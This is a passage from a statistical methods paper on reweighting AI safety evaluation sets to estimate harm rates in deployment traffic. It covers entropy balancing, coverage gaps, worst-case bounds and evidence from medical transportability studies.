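b₀ + b·φ* + Σ pᵢ{yᵢ − b₀ − b·Φ(xᵢ)} = Σ pᵢyᵢ.

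The regression cancels because the weighted features already average φ*. Zhao and Percival note that this happens whether or not the regression is correct.

In the four-cell example, ordinary least squares predicts a harm rate of 15% for items with both features, 5% for items with one and −5% for items with neither. These predictions average −3% over traffic, which is impossible for a harm rate. The weighted average of the regression's errors is +3.2 percentage points, and adding it brings the augmented estimate back to exactly 0.2%.

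Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2025), in *Covariate Balancing and the Equivalence of Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, prove more generally that simple weighting, augmented weighting and weighted linear regression give numerically identical estimates when the weights come from conditions that force exact balance. Entropy balancing is the case in which the underlying model of group membership is logistic. An evaluator therefore can't use agreement among the three estimates as a robustness check.

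A regression can help only if it uses features outside Φ or is nonlinear in the features in Φ. In either case, the evaluator needs to know more about traffic than φ*.

### Harm models that need more than averages

For a rare harm, a model in which risks multiply is often more natural than one in which they add. Suppose the harm rate is 0.02% for prompts with neither feature and each feature multiplies it by 30, giving 0.6% for prompts with one and 18% for prompts with both, and that the evaluator has estimated these rates perfectly. The overall harm rate is 1.48% if 8% of traffic has both features but 0.30% if only 1% does, even though the rates for each type of prompt and the separate shares of A and B are the same in both cases.

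Putting the average feature values into the model does not work either. With A and B both set to 0.1, the predicted harm rate is 0.02% × 30^0.2, or about 0.04%, which is far too low for both kinds of traffic. Chandler and Ishak (2026) call this error aggregation bias in *Anchors Away*, a paper on comparing medical treatments across separate trials. Their formula for yes/no features weights the predicted outcome for each combination of features by the share of the population with that combination. *Parametric G-computation for Compatible Indirect Treatment Comparisons with Limited Individual Patient Data* (2021) likewise averages predictions over the joint distribution of the features.

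Medical statisticians seldom have that joint distribution, so they often simulate patients whose separate characteristics match the published summaries, and borrow the correlations between characteristics from the trial for which they hold individual records. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* (2020) states the assumption that the correlations are identical in both trials. Chandler and Ishak found that moderate errors in the correlations had little effect on their results. But *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) reports that ignoring differences in correlation can cause bias.

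The assumption is much harder to defend for safety evaluations. Two trials of the same disease recruit patients from roughly similar populations, whereas curators largely decide how dangerous subjects and jailbreak wording are correlated in an evaluation set. In the four-cell example, a simulation that used the evaluation set's correlation would estimate that 1% of traffic has both features, as entropy balancing does.

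### Whether harm is linear in practice

The multiplicative example also suggests why linear harm is unlikely in a safety evaluation. For prompts with both A and B, adding their separate effects predicts a harm rate of 1.18%, but the actual rate is 18%. A well-defended model will often fail only when several things go wrong together, such as when a dangerous request is worded in a way that gets past the safeguards. Ben-Michael and colleagues expect the separate effects of voters' characteristics to be stronger than their interactions, which is why matching the separate shares often works tolerably in polling. That expectation may well be wrong for harmful outputs.

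Some evaluations measure topic and wording together. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories and found that jailbreak attacks lowered the average safety score by 19.81%. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "resilience gap" for each hazard, the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share under attack. If harm were linear in separate indicators for hazard and attack, a model's gap would be the same for every hazard. An evaluator could check this, but the benchmark's automated judge has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, and these errors could hide modest differences between hazards.

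Even if jailbreak wording added the same risk for every hazard in such a benchmark, harm might not be linear across all traffic, because every benchmark prompt concerns a hazard and most of what users send does not. Linearity would require jailbreak wording to add as much risk to a request for a soup recipe as to a request for a nerve agent.

Continuous features cause a different problem, because a straight line fits poorly when the harm rate is nearly zero for most prompts and then jumps. The line either misses the jump or goes negative elsewhere. Suppose an evaluation set has equal numbers of 100-, 200- and 400-word prompts, and the model produces harm on 6% of the 400-word prompts and none of the others. If the developer reports that prompts in deployment average 150 words, entropy balancing gives the 400-word prompts 6.7% of the weight, for an estimated harm rate of 0.4%. With that mean,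 the true rate could be zero, if traffic is half 100-word and half 200-word prompts, or 1%, if it is five-sixths 100-word and one-sixth 400-word prompts. The share of prompts longer than 300 words would distinguish the two cases.

Indicators for complete cells remove the linearity problem altogether. Divide all prompts into cells, and let the features be a yes/no indicator for each one. The harm rate is then

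h(x) = Σ h_c · 1(x is in cell c),

where h_c is the rate in cell c. This is linear in the indicators whatever the rates are. The density ratio also takes one value per cell, so its logarithm is linear too. Both conditions hold automatically, and entropy balancing becomes post-stratification.

The estimate now depends on the two basic assumptions, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability must hold within each cell. If a cell covers lengths from 100 to 500 words and the harm rate jumps at 300, the assumption would fail if users and curators favoured different parts of that range. Positivity becomes harder to meet as the number of cells grows.

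### Whether curation gives a log-linear density ratio

If harm is not linear in the features, the estimate depends on how the curators' choices relate to traffic. For two yes/no features, the log-linear condition requires the odds ratio between the features to be the same in the evaluation set and in traffic. In the four-cell example, it is 1 in the evaluation set and (8% × 88%)/(2% × 2%) = 176 in traffic, so the condition fails. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects* notes that weighting to separate summaries appears to assume unrelated features in the target population, but that the real assumption is more nuanced. With two yes/no features, the real assumption is that the odds ratios are equal.

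Curators can meet this condition without trying to. Suppose they select items from a pool of real prompts that resembles deployment traffic. Compared with prompts that have neither feature, they take prompts with only A or only B about 3.3 times as often, and prompts with both about 11 times as often (3.3 × 3.3). A set of 400 would then have about 186 items with both features, 14 with only A, 14 with only B and 186 with neither. Half the items have A and half have B, as in the original set, and the usage averages are still 10% each. But entropy balancing now gives 8% of the weight to the items with both features. With a harm rate of 20% among those items, the estimate is the correct 1.6%.

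Quotas by topic can work for the same reason. If curators draw a fixed number of real prompts at random from each topic, the density ratio depends only on topic. Topic shares are then enough for a consistent estimate, even if harm also depends on wording, language and length, because the prompts drawn from each topic have the same mix of these features as users' prompts on that topic.

Writing prompts from scratch gives no such guarantee. The MLCommons safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories, and its designers meant them to reproduce distinct hazardous scenarios. This design may spread prompts sensibly across the hazards, but it doesn't ensure that the prompts on each subject are phrased as ordinary users would phrase them.

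Adversarial selection may or may not fit the multiplying pattern. A team that separately seeks out dangerous subjects and jailbreak wording in a pool of real prompts may come close to it. A rule that keeps only prompts with at least one of the two features does not, because it removes every prompt that has neither.

Selecting prompts because the model failed on them is worse, since it breaks exchangeability. Suppose the model fails on 20% of prompts in a cell, and a red team keeps every failure but only a tenth of the successes. The measured harm rate in that cell rises to 71%, and no weights based on the features can restore it to 20%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that baselines using adversarially selected production data forecast misbehaviour rates less well than simulated deployment did, though we can't tell from this comparison which assumption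 failed.

The choice of scale matters for continuous features. If a feature is normally distributed in both populations, the logarithm of the density ratio is quadratic, so matching the mean and variance is enough. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* recommends transforming a skewed feature to look roughly normal before matching its moments. Prompt length is skewed, with many short messages and a few very long ones, so a developer could publish the mean and variance of its logarithm. These reveal no more about any individual than the mean and variance of length itself.

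Sheng and colleagues also offer an alternative estimator that can use knowledge about selection. The analyst can specify a different form for the density ratio, including an interaction, while still using only the published averages. The model can have at most K + 1 unknown coefficients, because the K averages and the requirement that the weights sum to one give K + 1 equations. An evaluator who is confident that length played no part in selection could leave out its coefficient and try to estimate an interaction instead, provided the published averages contain enough information about it.

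If the model has fewer than K + 1 coefficients, the extra equations allow a chi-squared test of its fit. Ordinary entropy balancing has all K + 1 coefficients, which leaves no extra equations for the test, so the fact that it matches the averages is not evidence that its form is right.

### What a joint share adds

The developer can fix the estimate in the four-cell example by publishing one more number, the 8% of prompts that have both features. Once the product of A and B is added to Φ, entropy balancing gives the items with both features 8% of the weight. The estimated harm rate is then 8% × 20%, or 1.6%, and more items bring it closer to the true rate.

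The standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.32 percentage points because the cell where harm occurs now has eight times as much weight. The 95% interval, roughly 1.0% to 2.2%, is much wider than before but contains the true rate.

A developer who will not release the exact joint share can still help by giving a range. Knowing only that the share lies between 5% and 10% narrows the possible harm rate from 0–2% to 1–2%, before allowing for sampling error. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects* notes that medical researchers rarely publish correlations or joint distributions but that others could ask for them. Making the same request of developers seems reasonable.

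With more features, an evaluator has to choose which joint shares to request, since ten yes/no features form 45 pairs. The evaluation data can help because they show how strongly each pair interacts in producing harm. For A and B, the interaction is the harm rate with both, minus the rates with only A and only B, plus the rate with neither, which comes to 20 percentage points. The weights imply a joint share of 1%, but the true share could be as high as 10%, so leaving this pair out could make the estimate too low by up to 9% × 20%, or 1.8 percentage points. The evaluator can repeat this calculation for every pair and request the joint shares whose omission could cause the largest errors. The calculation ignores combinations of three or more features, and pair shares do not correct the errors those combinations can cause.

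Polling offers a real example of the error a missing combination can cause. Many state polls before the 2016 US presidential election failed to predict the winner, particularly in the Upper Midwest. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence that part of the error came from failing to adjust for education, race and region in combination. Matching every combination was not feasible, however, because there were too many. In a Pew survey of 2,062 people, the eight characteristics the researchers considered formed 12,347 combinations, and those with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

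Their compromise matches each feature's share exactly and the shares of feature combinations approximately, giving priority to combinations of fewer features. They then fit a model of the outcome and use it to correct for the remaining imbalance. Because they know the size of every cell in the population, the model can include interactions or curves, and the correction does not cancel as it would with a linear regression in Φ. An evaluator with a table of cell shares could do the same without seeing any user prompts.

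## Theory: evaluation sets that miss part of the traffic

The proofs of consistency assume positivity, which means that every kind of prompt users send must have a chance of appearing in the evaluation set. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) warns that the equivalent assumption can be hard to verify in medical data, and an evaluator who has only usage averages is in a worse position to check it than a researcher with patient records. Some gaps in coverage make the averages impossible to match, which alerts the evaluator, but others stay hidden because the averages can still be matched exactly. Even a set with no gaps may contain so few ordinary prompts that it reveals little about most of the traffic.

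### Averages that no weights can match

Suppose the four-cell evaluation set loses its 100 ordinary items, which have neither a dangerous subject (A) nor jailbreak wording (B). Every remaining item has at least one of the features, so no positive weights can bring both down to their 10% shares of traffic. Matching those shares would require weights of −0.8 for the cell with both features and 0.9 for each of the other two cells, and entropy balancing does not allow negative weights.

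This kind of failure is good evidence that the evaluation set misses part of the traffic. If the usage averages are correct and lie outside the set's convex hull, then users send some prompts unlike any in the set.

An evaluation set may also miss part of the traffic by chance. Parkitny, Aballéa and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust PAICs in Rare Diseases?*, point out that a small trial can lack a subgroup by chance even if its rules would have admitted those patients. Likewise, if a curation procedure yields a long Spanish prompt 1% of the time, a set of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing none. Drawing more items under the same rules will fix a chance gap like this, but not one caused by rules that exclude Spanish.

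Evaluators can also overlook the failure, because software may return weights anyway. Glimm and Yau (2021), in *Geometric approaches to assessing the numerical feasibility for conducting matching-adjusted indirect comparisons*, give an artificial example with two features, where each target is within its feature's range but the pair is outside the hull. The target averages were 6.5 and 7.7, but a general-purpose optimiser returned weights that produced averages of 5.7 and 7.4, with nearly all the weight on one observation. Glimm and Yau found that in such cases the answer can change with the starting values and the number of iterations, and that the optimiser's convergence message is unreliable.

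In the four-cell set without ordinary items, an optimiser run to convergence would move all the weight to the single-feature cells, half to each. The shares of A and B would stop at 50%, and the estimated harm rate would approach zero. Someone who read only the estimate might wrongly conclude that the model rarely causes harm in deployment.

The simplest safeguard is to compare the weighted averages with their targets. Jann reports that judging convergence by the remaining mismatch is more robust when a perfect match is impossible. Glimm and Yau recommend using linear programming before fitting to check whether any non-negative weights sum to one and match the target averages. This check always finishes in a finite number of steps. For one subgroup of real patients, with eight variables to match, it showed that no such weights existed. The optimiser eventually converged on the same data,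 but some of the weighted averages had moved away from their targets.

Weights can almost always exist even when coverage is poor, so finding them is weak evidence of good coverage. In the most extreme setting that *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* simulated, with 140 patients and poor overlap between the two trials, weights failed to exist in only 1 of 5,000 datasets.

Matching fewer averages can make an impossible problem solvable, but it can also remove the warning that the evaluation set misses part of the traffic. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* left standard deviations unmatched partly to ensure that a solution existed, which was reasonable there because the simulated trials had equal standard deviations on average. In the set without ordinary items, dropping the target for jailbreak wording would also produce a solution. The B-only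 cell would get 90% of the weight and the other two cells 5% each, for an estimated harm rate of 1%. But 95% of the weighted set would then have jailbreak wording, compared with 10% of traffic.

### A gap behind perfectly matched averages

Now suppose the evaluation set has ordinary items and items with both features, but none with only one.

| Cell | Items | Measured harm rate | Share after entropy balancing | Share of traffic |
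|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| A only | 0 | unknown | 0% | 9% |
| B only | 0 | unknown | 0% | 9% |
| Neither | 100 | 0% | 90% | 81% |

Each feature appears in 10% of traffic and 10% of the weighted set, and the estimated harm rate is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The usual diagnostics look good. The effective sample size is 122 out of 200 items, or 61%, compared with 37% for the complete four-cell set, and no item has more than 1.8 times the average weight. Yet 18% of traffic is untested. Glimm and Yau caution that a high effective sample size can result from leaving important variables out of the matching. Here it is high because the evaluation set is missing whole cells.

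The perfect match is possible only because A and B always occur together in this set and the developer happens to report the same share for both. If the shares were 10% and 12%, no weights could match both. Some software might still drop B from the fit as a duplicate of A, which would hide the problem. Jann notes that duplicates can remain unbalanced and suggests judging the final fit on the complete list of features.

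If the evaluation set lacks only items with jailbreak wording (B) and no dangerous subject (A), weights exist whenever A is more common than B in traffic, with no coincidence needed. If A has a 10% share and B has 5%, entropy balancing gives 5% of the weight to items with both features, 5% to items with only A and 90% to items with neither. Yet up to 5% of traffic could have jailbreak wording without a dangerous subject.

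With many features, a set can match the averages even when many of its cells are empty. One of Glimm and Yau's real examples had between 100 and 200 patients and nine yes/no variables, which could form 288 combinations of patient characteristics. At least 88 combinations had no patient, yet weights that matched the averages still existed. Whether this mattered depends on how many people in the target population had the missing combinations, which can't be determined from the published averages.

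If some weighting of the evaluation set matches the averages that the developer published, then traffic made up entirely of prompts like those in the set, in those proportions, would have the same averages. A match therefore can't show whether the evaluation set misses part of the real traffic.

A gap can also involve a property that nobody measured. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) discusses a trial of cash grants in Uganda whose participants had all applied for a grant and passed a screening. The wider population included people without the initiative or connections to do so. Measuring initiative would not have solved this, because the trial contained nobody who lacked it. Similarly, an evaluation set made only of opening messages can be reweighted to match the topic and language shares of traffic even if half the prompts in that traffic come late in long conversations.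 If the developer also published the mean number of earlier turns, no reweighting could match it, because every item in the evaluation set has zero earlier turns.

Additional averages can therefore reveal a gap in the evaluation set. Suppose the developer in the two-cell example also reports that 1% of prompts have both features. Every item in the set with A also has B, so A and the combination always have the same share, and no weights can give A 10% and the combination 1%.

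### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who knows how much traffic is untested can calculate how much it matters. Let q be the untested share, μ_C the harm rate in the rest of traffic, and μ_U the harm rate among untested prompts. Then

μ* = (1 − q) μ_C + q μ_U.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, use the same split for a clinic where 57% of patients are women and the only trial data come from men. The data can identify the men's part of the average but not the women's. Since any harm rate lies between 0 and 1,

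(1 − q) μ_C ≤ μ* ≤ (1 − q) μ_C + q.

In the two-cell example, q is 18%. If the measured harm rates are exact, the tested cells contribute 1% × 20% + 81% × 0% = 0.2%. The harm rate in traffic is therefore between 0.2% and 18.2%. The estimate of 2% falls in this range, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other value in the range.

The range is always q wide, however many items the evaluator tests in the other cells. Huang says that bounds of this kind, which Charles Manski proposed for studies with dropouts, tend to be extremely wide. The problem is worse for rare harms, because to show without further assumptions that a harm rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need the untested share to be below 0.1% too.

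With only the usage averages, the evaluator doesn't know q. If s is the share of traffic with both features, each single-feature cell holds 10% − s, so

q = 2 × (10% − s).

Since s can be anything from 0% to 10%, the untested share ranges from 20% down to 0%. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Entropy balancing on this set implies s = 10%, the only value at which the untested share is zero.

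The same calculation works with more features. The evaluator treats the traffic share of every cell as unknown, requires the shares to reproduce the published averages, and assigns each untested cell a harm rate of 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. Linear programming then finds the lowest and highest overall harm rates, as well as the largest possible untested share. Even with ten yes/no features, the problem is small for linear programming software. Computing this range before publishing a single figure shows whether the range is too wide to be useful.

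### Extrapolating along a straight line

The 2% estimate would be right if harm were linear in the two features. In the tested cells, A and B together raise the harm rate by 20 percentage points, so under linearity their separate effects add up to 20 points. Each single-feature cell holds 9% of traffic, so together they contribute 9% × 20%, or 1.8%, however the effect divides between A and B. Adding the 0.2% from the tested cells gives 2%.

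Here are four possibilities that fit the evaluation results equally well.

| Harm rate, A only | Harm rate, B only | True harm rate in traffic | Entropy balancing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 15% | 5% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 3.8% | 2% |

In the top row, the model fails only when a dangerous subject and jailbreak wording occur together, and the estimate is ten times the true rate. In the bottom row, either feature alone is enough to make the model fail, and the estimate is about half the true rate. Adding more items to the tested cells could never distinguish these cases.

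Testing one of the single-feature cells would not check linearity either. A linear model of two yes/no features has three coefficients, so it fits any three cell rates exactly, and only the rate in the missing fourth cell could show that the model is wrong. With more features, an evaluator can check whether harm is linear among the combinations that the set covers. A good fit would be encouraging, but the untested combinations might still not fit the model.

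Continuous features pose the same difficulty. Suppose the evaluation items have between 50 and 500 words, and harm rises steadily with length over that range. In traffic, 5% of prompts have 2,000 words and the rest average about 105, for an overall mean of 200. The evaluator can reweight the items to match that mean, but the estimate is right only if the same trend continues to 2,000 words. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) handles such cases by dividing the feature's range into a region with positivity and one without.

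A regression extrapolates more openly, since the analyst can see which predictions lie outside the data. Parkitny and colleagues note that it still relies on a strong and often unverifiable assumption that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same outside the data. Regression cannot extrapolate to a category with no items. If the set contains no Spanish prompts, the analyst cannot estimate the effect of Spanish.

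Zhao and Percival point out that an entropy balancing estimate always lies within the range of the observed outcomes. This prevents impossible results such as a negative harm rate. But if none of the evaluation items produces harm, the estimate is zero whatever the usage averages are, even if the model often causes harm in the untested traffic.

### Thin coverage

Suppose an evaluation set has 900 adversarial items and 100 ordinary ones, while 99.5% of traffic is ordinary. The set covers both kinds of prompt, so positivity holds. Each ordinary item gets a weight of 0.995/100 = 0.00995, and each adversarial item gets 0.005/900, or about 0.0000056. So

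Σpᵢ² = 100 × 0.00995² + 900 × 0.0000056² ≈ 0.0099,

and the effective sample size is about 101. Adding another 9,000 adversarial items would leave it at 101.

If the model produces harm on 90 of the adversarial items and none of the ordinary ones, the estimated harm rate is 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%. The usual standard error depends on how much grades vary among items with the same features. The ordinary items all have the same grade, so they add nothing to it. The standard error is therefore only 0.005 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.06%.

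That interval is far too narrow. If the true harm rate among ordinary prompts is r, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 of them is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when r is 2.95%. The ordinary items therefore rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. This follows the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after n trials without an event at roughly 3/n, because −log 0.05 is about 3. The overall harm rate could be as high as 99.5% × 2.95% + 0.05%, or about 3%, which is 60 times the estimate.

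The complete four-cell set has the same weakness. Its 100 ordinary items carry 81% of the weight and showed no harm, but their true harm rate could still be high enough to add 2.4 percentage points to the 0.2% estimate. The standard error of 0.04 points for this set leaves out that uncertainty because it treats the zero rates as exact.

Concentrated weights also make the estimate sensitive to single results. If one of the 100 ordinary items produced harm, or the grader wrongly marked one as harmful, the estimate would rise from 0.05% to about 1%.

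Glimm and Yau prove that when a feature is continuous, the weights rise steadily in one direction. The largest weights therefore fall on items at the edge of the data, which may not be the items most like average traffic. Suppose an evaluation set has equal numbers of items with 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 words, and prompts in traffic average 250 words. Entropy balancing gives 39% of the weight to the 100-word items, 24% to the 200-word items and 15% to the 300-word items. The estimate depends most on the shortest prompts in the set, although the typical user may write longer ones.

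Weighting often greatly reduces precision in medicine, where analysts use it to compare trials of similar patients. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* cites two reviews of published applications, in which weighting reduced the effective sample size by 70% and 80% on average and by as much as 98% in some cases. It also notes that overlap must shrink as analysts match more features. In the four-cell set, matching one feature that falls from 50% of items to 10% of traffic keeps 61% of the effective sample size, and matching both keeps 37%. Matching ten unrelated features of this kind would keep 0.7%, so a set of 10,000 items would have an effective sample size of about 71.

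Trimming extreme weights does little to fix thin coverage. *Target Aggregate Data Adjustment Method for Transportability Analysis* (Yan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) caps weights at the 99th percentile. In the set with 900 adversarial items, a tenth of all items share the largest weight, so this cap would change nothing. A stricter cap would shift weight towards adversarial items, but the evaluator would learn nothing more about ordinary prompts.

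### What it costs to repair coverage

*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, describes feasibility assessments to carry out before estimating anything, including whether the study covers the target population. Sheng and colleagues say researchers can judge this from the study's design and the available summaries. For a safety evaluation, that means comparing the curation rules with what the product lets people do. If users can upload files, hold long conversations or write in forty languages, the evaluator should look for items of each kind, whether or not the developer publishes an average for it.

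If there is a gap, the most modest response is to restrict the claim to the traffic that the set covers. In the two-cell example, the harm rate among the covered 82% of traffic is 0.2%/0.82, or about 0.24%. An outside evaluator can't get this figure from the published averages, which describe all traffic. The developer would have to recalculate the averages without single-feature prompts. Each feature's share would then fall from 10% to 1.2%, and entropy balancing would give the correct 0.24%.

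The restricted figure also applies only to the kinds of prompts the evaluation set covers. Zivich and colleagues observe that a clinic with trial data only on men must still decide what to offer women. Similarly, users will keep sending the excluded prompts, and these may be the riskier ones. A restricted claim should at least include the share of traffic excluded, which again has to come from the developer.

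The evaluator can address the gap directly by writing items for the empty cells. Suppose they add 100 items with only A and 100 with only B, and none produces harm. By the rule of three, the average harm rate across the two cells is at most about 1.5%, so this 18% of traffic adds at most about 0.27 percentage points to the overall rate. Without the new items, it could have added up to 18 points. Writing and grading 200 items is little work for such a large improvement. But the new items must resemble what users send in those cells, and an outside evaluator may have to guess what that is.

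Evaluators could write fewer new prompts by combining existing evaluation sets. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) shows that when researchers pool several trials, the trials must cover the target population together, but no single trial has to cover all of it. So an evaluator could pool a jailbreak benchmark with a set of everyday questions. Exchangeability must then hold for the pooled items, and the evaluator would have to measure every feature the same way across sets and regrade all the outputs under one rule.

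If adding new items is impractical, the evaluator can narrow the worst-case bounds by stating an assumption that readers can judge. In the two-cell example, it might be reasonable to assume that prompts with one risky feature are no more likely to produce harm than prompts with both. The untested rates then lie between 0% and 20%, and the overall rate lies between 0.2% and 3.8%. The evaluator can also calculate how high the harm rate on untested prompts would have to be for the overall rate to reach a given limit. For a limit of 1%, it would have to be (1% − 0.2%)/18%, or about 4.4%, and people who know the model can debate whether that is plausible.

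Huang offers a similar calculation for treatment effects. After weighting, the Ugandan grants raised vocational training by an estimated 207 hours. To cancel this effect, people of a kind missing from the trial would have to make up 37% of the population, and the difference between them and everyone else would have to explain 37% of the variation in the effect. For earnings, both figures were 18%, so that result is more sensitive to a missing group. Huang also suggests leaving out a group that the study did cover to see how much the omission matters. Deleting the single-feature cells from the complete four-cell set raises the estimated harm rate from 0.2% to 2%, so an evaluator should worry about any other missing cell.

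Zivich and colleagues build a model of the missing group from outside knowledge, such as other studies or expert opinion, with a range of plausible values for whatever is unknown. They argue that this makes weaker assumptions than leaving out a feature or applying the covered group's result to everyone, because both of those assume that the missing group makes no difference. But the answer then depends partly on judgement, and for a new model with unfamiliar failures, there may be little outside knowledge to use.

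To address both gaps and thin coverage, an evaluator can divide traffic into strata, or kinds of prompt, and set a quota of evaluation items for each with its share of traffic in mind. Reversing the earlier proportions, to 900 ordinary items and 100 adversarial ones, raises the effective sample size from 101 to about 909. If the model again failed on 10% of adversarial items and no ordinary ones, the estimate would still be 0.05%, but its upper limit would fall from about 3% to about 0.4%.

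Quotas strictly proportional to traffic would leave only 5 adversarial items in 1,000, which is too few. Even the 900-to-100 split gives up most of the set's power to find rare failures under attack, so a developer would probably want to keep the adversarial set and add the ordinary items to it. Ideally the ordinary items would be real prompts drawn at random within each stratum, which would also make exchangeability more credible, but only the developer can draw them. By the rule of three, showing that ordinary prompts lead to harm less than once in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 of them without a single failure.

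## Simulations and medical data where the true answer is known

An outside evaluator who reweights a safety evaluation can't check the result against real traffic, because only the developer could measure the harm rate there. Statisticians can check their estimates in simulations, where they create both populations and can compute the true answer, and in some medical databases, which also include outcomes for the target patients. The studies below don't involve language models, but they show how much error entropy balancing leaves when its conditions fail, and whether its confidence intervals reflect that error.

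### Four simulated scenarios

The simulation closest to the evaluator's problem comes from Sheng and colleagues, who estimated a single average outcome in the target population from summary statistics alone. Each simulated case has a continuous feature x₁ and two yes/no features, x₂ and x₃, whose probabilities depend on x₁. The log-odds of the outcome are

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 4x₁x₂ − 2.

The analyst sees every source case but only four averages from the target population: x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₁². The product x₁x₂ strongly affects the outcome, but its average is not published. The four scenarios differ in the density ratio w(x). Sheng and colleagues ran each one 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes, from 500 source and 250 target cases up to 1,000 of each. Coverage is the share of the 95% confidence intervals that contained the true rate, so it should be about 95%.

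| Scenario | log w(x), apart from a constant | Average error, unweighted (points) | Average error, entropy balancing (points) | Coverage, smallest samples | Coverage, largest samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.2x₁² | −3.1 | 0.0 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| ii | 0.4x₁ | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| iii | 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂ | −3.6 | −1.4 | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| iv | 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.4x₁x₂ | −5.2 | −1.9 | 88.0% | 76.3% |

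(The errors are for the largest samples, and coverage is for entropy balancing.)

In scenarios i and ii, the log density ratio is linear in the matched features. Entropy balancing removed essentially all of the error, and its intervals covered the true value at about the nominal rate. In scenarios iii and iv, the density ratio also depends on x₁x₂. Balancing removed a little over 60% of the error, and larger samples did not reduce the rest. In scenario iv, the error was −0.018 with the smallest samples and −0.019 with the largest. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so coverage fell. If both samples were another ten times larger, coverage would be only about 4%.

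The errors also fit the earlier formula, in which the limiting error is an average of the error in the weights times the outcome's departure from a straight line. Between scenarios iii and iv, the coefficient on the product term in the density ratio grows by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, and the remaining error grows by about the same proportion.

These scenarios test only the density-ratio half of double robustness. The outcome is never linear in the matched features, so the estimator succeeds in scenarios i and ii because of the density ratio alone, and both conditions fail in scenarios iii and iv. The same is true of a second set of runs with a continuous outcome, where coverage fell to 65.7% in scenario iv.

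The outcome was also far more common than most harms. The reported standard errors imply that it occurred in 40% to 60% of source cases. An error of 1.9 percentage points is small compared with that rate, but it is more than six times a harm rate of 0.3%. The absolute error would probably be smaller for a rare harm, but the relative error could be much larger, as in the four-cell example, where the estimate was an eighth of the true rate.

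### Breast cancer deaths

Sheng and colleagues then used data on real patients from SEER, a US cancer registry programme. Their source population was 3,140 breast cancer patients diagnosed in 2010, with a median household income above $75,000, in mid-sized metropolitan areas. The target population was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median household income below $40,000. The registry has survival times for both groups, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the target group's actual mortality at each month up to two years.

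They matched seven averages: the mean and second moment of tumour size, and the shares of patients who were 60 or older, had localised tumours, or tested positive for each of three tumour receptors. Most of these hardly differed between the groups. Age differed most clearly, with 54.6% of source patients and 64.5% of target patients aged 60 or older.

Balancing moved the mortality estimates towards the truth but left a gap. In a simulation the cause would be known, but here there are two possible explanations. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the log density ratio may not be linear in the matched features. Exchangeability may also have failed, since patients with the same age and tumour could have different chances of survival if one group had better access to care or if treatment improved between 2010 and 2015.

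### A density ratio with an interaction

To close the gap, Sheng and colleagues used their alternative, more flexible estimator. After comparing several forms for the density ratio, they settled on

w(x) = exp(α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃ + α₄x₄ + α₅x₁² + α₆x₁x₂),

where x₁ is now tumour size, x₂ is being 60 or older, x₃ is localised stage and x₄ is a positive oestrogen-receptor test. The last term allows the age difference between the groups to vary with tumour size.

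Nobody published an average for that product, so the researchers needed other information to estimate its coefficient. They left two receptors out of the density ratio because similar proportions of source and target patients were positive for them (14.2% and 14.5% for one, 73.9% and 74.2% for the other). They still required the averages for those receptors to match after weighting. This gave eight equations for seven unknown coefficients, with one equation for each of the seven averages and one requiring the weights to average 1.

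With an equation to spare, the model can be wrong in a way that shows. No choice of seven numbers will usually satisfy eight equations exactly, but if the model is right, the leftover mismatch should be no larger than sampling noise would produce. The test statistic is

T = n · h̄ᵀ W⁻¹ h̄,

where h̄ lists the eight mismatches and W describes how much they should vary by chance. If the model is right, T follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of equations minus the number of coefficients. Here that is one. Economists call this an overidentification test.

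Sheng and colleagues tried interactions between tumour size and three other variables. The test rejected the models with stage and with oestrogen-receptor status (p below 0.01 for each), but not the one with age (p = 0.26). Over 24 months, estimates from the age model were close to the target group's actual mortality, which lay inside the 95% confidence intervals. However, each month's figure includes deaths from earlier months, so this result is closer to one successful check than to 24 independent ones.

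An evaluator could run the same test on a model of how curators chose prompts, but it would miss several kinds of error:

- The test uses only features, never outcomes. If low-income patients died more often than richer patients with the same tumours, T would not change. In a safety evaluation, it couldn't detect that red-teamers' prompts are more provocative than users' prompts with the same measured features.
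- One spare equation checks one combination of the averages. Many wrong density ratios satisfy all eight equations and imply different mortality.
- A p-value of 0.26 means only that the data did not contradict the model. A small evaluation set would let worse models through.

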